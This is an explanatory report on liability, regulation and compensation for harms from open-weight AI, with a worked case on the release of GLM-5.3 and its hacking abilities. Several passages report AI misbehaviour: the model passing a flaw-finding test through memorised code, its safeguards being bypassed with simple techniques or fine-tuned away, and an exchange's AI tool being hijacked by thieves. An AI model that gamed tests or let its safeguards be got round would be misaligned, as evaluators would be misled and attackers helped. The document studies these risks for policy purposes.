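The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. A provider breaks the law if it intends its system for this purpose, or if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and correct misuse. A provider that failed to take reasonable precautions therefore cannot use the user's free choice as a defence.

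It is still debatable whether the ban covers open weights. The foreseeable-misuse rule covers only results that people can get without "significant technical modification", and lawmakers did not specify whether fine-tuning away a model's refusals counts. The ban also applies to AI systems, and a file of weights may not count as one until someone adds the software to run it. The separate exemption for open-source systems does not lift the ban, since Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes that prohibited and high-risk systems are not exempt.

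Before the ban was final, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the social effects of automated decisions, warned that the ban could restrict open-source AI too much. The group wanted it to cover only providers that both lacked adequate safeguards and failed to act against misuse. The final rule requires providers to have safeguards and to act against misuse, but their actions against misuse need only be reasonable for the way they distribute their systems, including open-source release. Regulators therefore shouldn't expect a developer to recall files it can't reach, but they can ask why it didn't clean the training data.

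### Product liability in Europe

Victims in the EU may find it easier to get compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive, which each member state has to put into national law, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants don't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused their injury. Courts can presume part of this when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Kimi K3.1 Pro and the other models published by early November fall under the 1985 rules, and lawyers have long disputed whether those cover software.

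The new directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer's model would normally be exempt. If a company builds that model into a product it sells, that company, not the volunteer, is liable for the defects. The exemption is harder to apply to a company that gives away weights and sells hosted access to the same model. The free download advertises its business, so a court could reasonably call the release commercial.

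The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss or an invasion of privacy by itself. A patient injured during a cyberattack might have a claim, but a hospital could not recover the ransom it paid, and a pensioner could not recover her stolen savings. A woman shown in fake sexual images would need evidence of psychological injury to claim for it.

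A maker can't reduce its liability just because another person's act contributed to the damage. But the victim must first show a defect, and courts haven't yet decided whether a model is defective because criminals can retrain it. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it counts as the manufacturer of the new version. This rule could apply to a company that sells a badly altered model, but it is little use against an anonymous uploader.

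### American law

Americans harmed by AI mostly rely on ordinary state law about negligence and defective products. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character Technologies over her son's suicide on the theory that its chatbot app was a defective product. The parties later settled, so the case left no final ruling. The company also ran the app itself, so the case is a weak guide to who is liable when someone else downloads a model's weights and runs them.

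California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. It applies to both open and closed models. As enacted, it lets the state seek up to $1 million per violation but does not entitle victims to damages. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Another California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that a criminal's choice caused it.

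The federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove sexual images within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not cover the models that make the images, so a victim can get a picture removed while the model stays online.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A licence that forbids fraud or weapons research adds little, because most of what it forbids is already illegal. Tse and colleagues report that people who upload altered versions of a model do not reliably keep the licence's restrictions. Usually only the developer can enforce the licence, not a victim who never signed it.

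A developer could make better use of its licence by requiring commercial hosts to keep logs, investigate complaints and remove abusive accounts. A developer that learns of a serious breach and does nothing can no longer cite the licence as proof of good intentions. A model can lose its open-source status under the AI Act if its licence imposes broad restrictions, though the Commission accepts narrow and proportionate safety terms.

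### Insurance and a fund for victims

Liability gives a developer little reason to be careful when the possible harm exceeds everything it owns. Suppose a company worth $5 billion releases a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion. The company can lose at most its own value, so its expected payment is $50 million, and other people bear the remaining 99 per cent of the expected harm.

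Compulsory insurance would make more money available for victims, and insurers would demand tests before they offered cover. But they have no long record of losses from open weights to base prices on, and one model could lead to thousands of claims at once. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Since 1957, federal law has combined private insurance with a cap on liability, and reactor operators now also share a pool that pays for larger accidents. A cap leaves the public with some of the risk, so it is hard to justify for an industry that can choose a safer way to release its product.

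A compensation fund could pay victims without waiting for anyone to trace a model. Since the 1980s, an American programme funded by a small tax on each vaccine dose has paid people who suffer certain injuries after vaccination, without requiring them to prove fault. A fund for fake sexual images could pay for counselling, lost wages and help with removals. If it paid $50,000 each to 2,000 people a year, it would need $100 million annually, or 0.1 per cent of $100 billion in AI revenue. Companies that sell hosting or closed models should contribute, because a free download produces no revenue to tax and closed models also cause harm. The rate should be lower for developers whose models perform well in safety tests after being altered, since a flat charge would not reward care.

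### Whether compensation can justify the risk

The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker acts rightly but still owes the owner compensation. A developer might similarly owe compensation for harm caused by a justified release. But offering to pay doesn't make a release right, just as leaving a generous cheque doesn't make it right to break someone's arm.

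Compensation repairs some losses better than others. A bank can restore stolen savings almost completely, though the victim has still been frightened. Money can help a girl whose classmates have shared fake nude pictures of her, but it can't make them forget the pictures, and it can't help people who have died. A developer can therefore use a well-funded promise of compensation to help justify a release whose main risk is modest financial loss, but not one that exposes people to a pandemic.

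Paying everyone in advance would not solve the problem either. Compensation would make the imposed risk fairer, but people still would not have agreed to it. A dollar for each of 8 billion people would cost $8 billion, and nobody could refuse the risk by returning the dollar.

### What the developer can still do

A developer still has duties after it loses control of the weights. If it discovers that the model has a dangerous ability, it should first warn the people who can defend against it, such as software makers or companies that sell synthetic DNA. Once they have had time to act, the developer should publish what it found, leaving out instructions that would help attackers. It can also pay engineers to repair free software and ask hosting sites to remove versions of the model that people have altered for abuse.

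The developer should look for harm too. Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring publicly available altered versions and studying how people abuse comparable hosted models, which may show what they are doing with private copies. EU law requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Elsewhere, much depends on what the company chooses to do, since Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary. Others can report problems through the EU's AI Office, which Mätzler reports has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models.

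After a developer releases a model's weights, its strongest remaining power is to withhold the next model. Before the first release, it could announce which kinds of harm would make it keep the successor private and name an outside reviewer to judge whether those harms have occurred. If criminals then used the first model to shut down hospitals, the company could refuse to give them a more capable one, though it couldn't undo the attacks.

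## A worked case, the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, warned that it was unusually good at hacking, and published the weights on 28 August. The company gave figures beforehand and several outside groups tested the model afterwards, so we can apply the preceding questions to this release in order and separate what Z.ai knew from what others found later.

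### What Z.ai knew before it published

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test with 1,507 tasks in which a model has to find a known flaw in a program's source code and confirm it by triggering an error. Z.ai reported a slightly lower score, 83.8 per cent, for Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was worse than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks. In a two-hour test, it completed 105 attack-building tasks, compared with 181 for Mythos 5, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. But its total was more than triple that of GLM-5.2 in June, which had completed 29 (news.baeke.info, 2026).

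Z.ai called this ability "emergent", which is only partly true. Axios reports that the company specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* concludes that Z.ai wanted a model better at finding flaws, but that the model's skill at exploiting them rose further than the company intended.

During the two-week delay, Z.ai planned to test the model further and strengthen its safeguards. Customers could already pay for hosted access, but Z.ai limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA. The licence for the published weights is permissive for everyone except the largest companies, which must go through a security review. Z.ai acknowledged before the release that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

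### What the release added

The CyberGym score got the most attention, but it is the least useful for judging marginal risk. GLM-5.3 scored only 4.5 points higher than Kimi K3, whose weights had been public since July and which scored 80.0 per cent in Z.ai's own comparison. The gap was larger on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Kimi K3 32.2 per cent. NIST, the American standards agency that runs CAISI, also put Kimi K3 at 32 per cent. The release therefore added little to people's ability to find known flaws, but a lot to their ability to exploit them.

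Z.ai did part of this step well by publishing these comparisons before it released the weights. But it published scores only for the model as built, with none for a copy fine-tuned for attacks, so the scores are a minimum estimate of what a skilled attacker could get from the model.

Four outside groups tested the model once its weights were public. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and Anthropic on 29 September. The security research firm Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute published theirs at the end of October. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives results from CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular, and 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes the Japanese test and gives CAISI's score.

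| Tester | Design | Result for GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts at each task | About 9.8 points out of 16 | Best open-weight model so far, about four months behind leading American ones |
| Anthropic | 410 attempts to build a working attack | 50 successes (12 per cent) | 56 successes (14 per cent) for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Irregular | 13 attacks with many stages on simulated networks | Completed 3 at least once | GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test |
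| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench, normally one attempt at each of 41 tasks | 8.34 points out of 16 | 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2 |

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells restricted access to its own best hacking models, so it benefits if people think open rivals are reckless. Still, Anthropic's main result fits the two government tests. The difference between 50 and 56 successes is too small to show which model is better, but Mythos Preview was the model Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simple techniques usually bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Claude. It concludes that the release significantly increased what malicious people can do, while accepting that the release can also help defenders.

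The Japanese institute nearly missed the danger. In its first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points, well below its predecessor, because it submitted no code for marking in 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers changed how their software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.3 then reached the most advanced stage in eight tasks, and in seven of these it could run arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 never got that far, nor did Kimi K3 when the American and British institutes tested it in July. The whole run cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per task.

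These attacks worked against one component of a browser, run without the protective layers that normally surround it. The flaws were also already known, so the model's training data might have included solutions to them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes a separate test by Irregular, in which researchers planted flaws in open-source programs. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined. A model that has memorised the original program can detect a planted change without being good at finding flaws in unfamiliar software.

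Memory explains much less of Irregular's results on simulated networks, where the model had to choose a route, recover from failed attempts and coordinate work across several machines. The model refused none of these tasks. Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

On this step, the critic of the release has the better argument, because criminals can run GLM-5.3 without a company watching them and no earlier open-weight model had built complete attacks this well. A defender can say that closed models were already better and that the release only narrowed the gap. GLM-5.3's four-month lag behind closed models was also not very surprising, since AISI had measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for earlier open-weight models.

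### Who was exposed and who gained

Before the launch, Z.ai and outside researchers used the model to search real software for flaws. They confirmed 2,436 in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. The oldest dated from 1981. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that some were in Android, Windows and macOS, which billions of people use.

When Z.ai announced the model, it had disclosed 53 of these flaws and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, as researchers normally do while software makers prepare fixes. Two weeks later, anyone with the hardware could use the same model to look for the same flaws. Z.ai had direct evidence that its model could find many serious flaws that nobody had fixed, although some makers may have finished their fixes by the time of the release, and a criminal would not necessarily find the flaws that Z.ai's partners had found. A list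 of flaws by project doesn't show who would suffer most from an attack. To learn that, Z.ai would have had to ask which hospitals or water companies relied on the software and how quickly they installed updates.

The benchmarks that Z.ai published with the model did not include a test of biological misuse either. A developer whose model improved unexpectedly at hacking has a particular reason to check its other dangerous abilities.

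The benefits for ordinary users were smaller than the announcement suggested. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of economically useful work, GLM-5.3 scored 60 points, the same as Kimi K3. It was cheaper, at $0.68 per task compared with $0.84, and it runs on less hardware. These advantages matter to a small company, but most people who wanted an open-weight model of about this ability already had one.

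Defenders gained more from the release. The Japanese testers estimated that GLM-5.3 cost $3.70 on average to reach the first stage of an attack, about half as much as Opus 4.8, and a company can use that ability to check its own systems. Z.ai said the world needed "an open shield" and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, but it could have run those scans while keeping the weights private. Releasing the weights mainly helped defenders who could not send their data to another company, or whose requests hosted models would refuse, as they refused Hugging Face's in July.

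Z.ai had its own reasons to publish. Its shares had risen more than 2,000 per cent between its stock market listing in January and late June, when GLM-5.2 attracted attention for coming close to American models. Although the shares fell 3.6 per cent on the day it announced GLM-5.3, the company had a lot to gain from showing that it was still catching up.

### Consent and the two-week window

Nobody asked the people at risk for their consent, and no existing body could have given it for them. Z.ai did give two weeks' public notice, which let others object, but it released the weights on schedule despite a warning from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He said on 17 August that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman runs a competitor, but Z.ai's own figures supported his point.

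Under Hansson's test of whether a system of risks is fair to each person in it, the scanning programme counts in Z.ai's favour because it gives people who use the repaired software some benefit in return for the risk. It does much less for the clinics that are easiest to attack, which are those that take months to install a repair.

Outside participants in the bug-finding trials included researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security firms such as Qi An Xin and Venustech. They were well qualified to find flaws, but the company that makes an operating system has to fix it. A defender-first window works best when it includes the people who write the fixes, and none of the participants named in reports of the trials makes Windows, macOS or Android.

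The window also has to be long enough for defenders to finish. At the illustrative rates used earlier, even defenders who need only three months on average have about a 14 per cent chance of finishing within two weeks. While the main model's weights were still private, Z.ai also published a smaller relative, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. If Flash has much of the main model's hacking ability, the window was even shorter.

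Defenders of the release can reasonably reply that Project Glasswing's members, including many of the most important software makers, had already spent nearly five months with a model of about the same hacking ability. Anthropic had announced that model, Mythos Preview, on 7 April, 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. But this head start came from a competitor's caution, and it helped organisations outside the programme only when members repaired software those organisations used.

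### Publishing before the outside tests

CAISI's assessment appeared 20 days after Z.ai released the weights, Anthropic's appeared after 32 days, and the other two appeared after about two months. The results could still help defenders prepare, but they came too late to affect the release. Z.ai could have given the model to one or two of these groups in August and waited for their findings before releasing the weights.

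Delaying the release of GLM-5.3 would have done unusually little harm. Kimi K3 already gave most users the same general ability, and Z.ai could have kept selling hosted access to GLM-5.3. Defenders who needed a private copy would have been worse off, though they could have used GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 in the meantime. The benefit of waiting was that the outside tests addressed the exact question Z.ai had said it was uncertain about.

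Z.ai scheduled the release two weeks in advance, to follow a period of safety evaluation and "hardening". Fixing a date in advance leaves little room to respond to a bad result. The company could instead have announced a threshold, such as an ExploitBench score above which it would keep the weights private until software makers had repaired the worst flaws.

Hardening could not have made the published model safe. When NIST (2026) assessed GLM-5.2 in July, it warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well these resist clever prompts. The later finding of weak safeguards is therefore less important than it first appears, because stronger ones would mainly have stopped casual users.

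Z.ai might answer that a rival would soon have published something similar. In July, an article in Lawfare had already called keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". Moonshot did release Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 82 days after Z.ai's announcement. If that model is roughly as good at hacking, Z.ai could have kept that ability from the public for at most those 82 days. But defenders who need three months on average would have had about a 59 per cent chance of finishing within 82 days, compared with 14 per cent within two weeks. In August, Z.ai could not have known when Moonshot would release its model, and Moonshot might have acted differently if GLM-5.3 had remained private.

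### What Z.ai still owes

Z.ai keeps a public record of the flaws it has reported, so outsiders can check whether they get fixed. It also helped write a risk framework for open-weight models in November. Both are useful, but neither would compensate a hospital for an attack. A defender would say that no open-weight developer offers compensation and that the criminal should pay. A critic would answer that Z.ai profits from the model's popularity and had been told how people might misuse it.

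Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings. It could still say which kinds of harm would lead it to keep GLM-5.3's successor private.

### What happened after the release

On 6 October, 39 days after the weights came out, Nathan Lambert argued that there was little public evidence that much had changed. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the core of that article. He thought GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made people fear Mythos, and that an accidental release of Mythos in April would have led to more attacks but not a disaster. People who warned of unprecedented harm had made a testable prediction, and he expected them to be wrong. Lambert builds open models himself, but he was right to ask for a prediction that someone could check.

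Thirty-nine days is a short test, though. If the release caused an average of one serious attack a month that investigators could trace to the model, the chance of seeing none by 6 October would be about 28 per cent. At one a year, it would be about 90 per cent. The absence of such attacks by that date is therefore fair evidence against an immediate wave of traceable attacks, but almost no evidence about rarer ones.

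Many attacks would also be hard to trace. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe had argued in July that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that a privately run model could help with many tasks. Such harm would look like a gradual rise in ordinary crime. His argument also helps the defence of the release a little, because he thought the older GLM-5.2 was already good enough to cause this harm.

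Later in October, software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws, including ones in the programming platform GitLab, that people began to speak of "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were overstretched. The surge in disclosures does not establish that GLM-5.3 caused harm, because disclosures count flaws rather than attacks and would also rise if defenders were searching harder. Lambert's best guess was that more people had joined the effort to repair the internet's software.

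The Binance exchange also lost billions of dollars to hackers that month. Lambert considered the cryptocurrency industry a poor guide to new dangers because thieves have been robbing it for years. The FBI blamed North Korea's TraderTraitor for the theft, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The thieves hijacked Binance's own AI tool, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026).

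There is better evidence that criminals use open-weight models in general. The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers installing them on cloud computers they had broken into, though it does not name GLM-5.3. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser. That goes further than the Japanese test of a single browser component. As Lambert points out, an attacker would still have to get people to visit the website.

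On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what was coming. He now described it as an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software, and he gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. But he still expected the industry to muddle through.

### Judging the decision apart from the outcome

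Someone who drives home drunk and hits nobody has still made a bad decision. Z.ai should likewise be judged on what it knew, or could easily have found out, by 28 August. Neither a quiet autumn nor a terrible attack next spring would by itself change how good its reasoning was. The outcome does help the next developer estimate the risk. If another year passes without serious harm from GLM-5.3, and investigators have been able to look for it properly, developers should lower their estimates for similar models.

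On the evidence available in August, Z.ai was right to warn the public and to delay. There was also a reasonable case for releasing the model eventually, because it would benefit defenders and rivals were catching up quickly. The release date is much harder to defend. Z.ai had just seen a dangerous ability more than triple on one of its own tests, and it had thousands of flaws that it could not yet safely disclose. It released the model before any of the four outside assessments appeared, although most users would have lost very little by waiting.

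Z.ai may have had private results that would weaken this criticism. If it had tested altered copies of the model and found them no more useful to criminals than Kimi K3, an August release would have been reasonable. The later tests make such a finding unlikely, since even the unaltered model did far better than Kimi K3 at building attacks.
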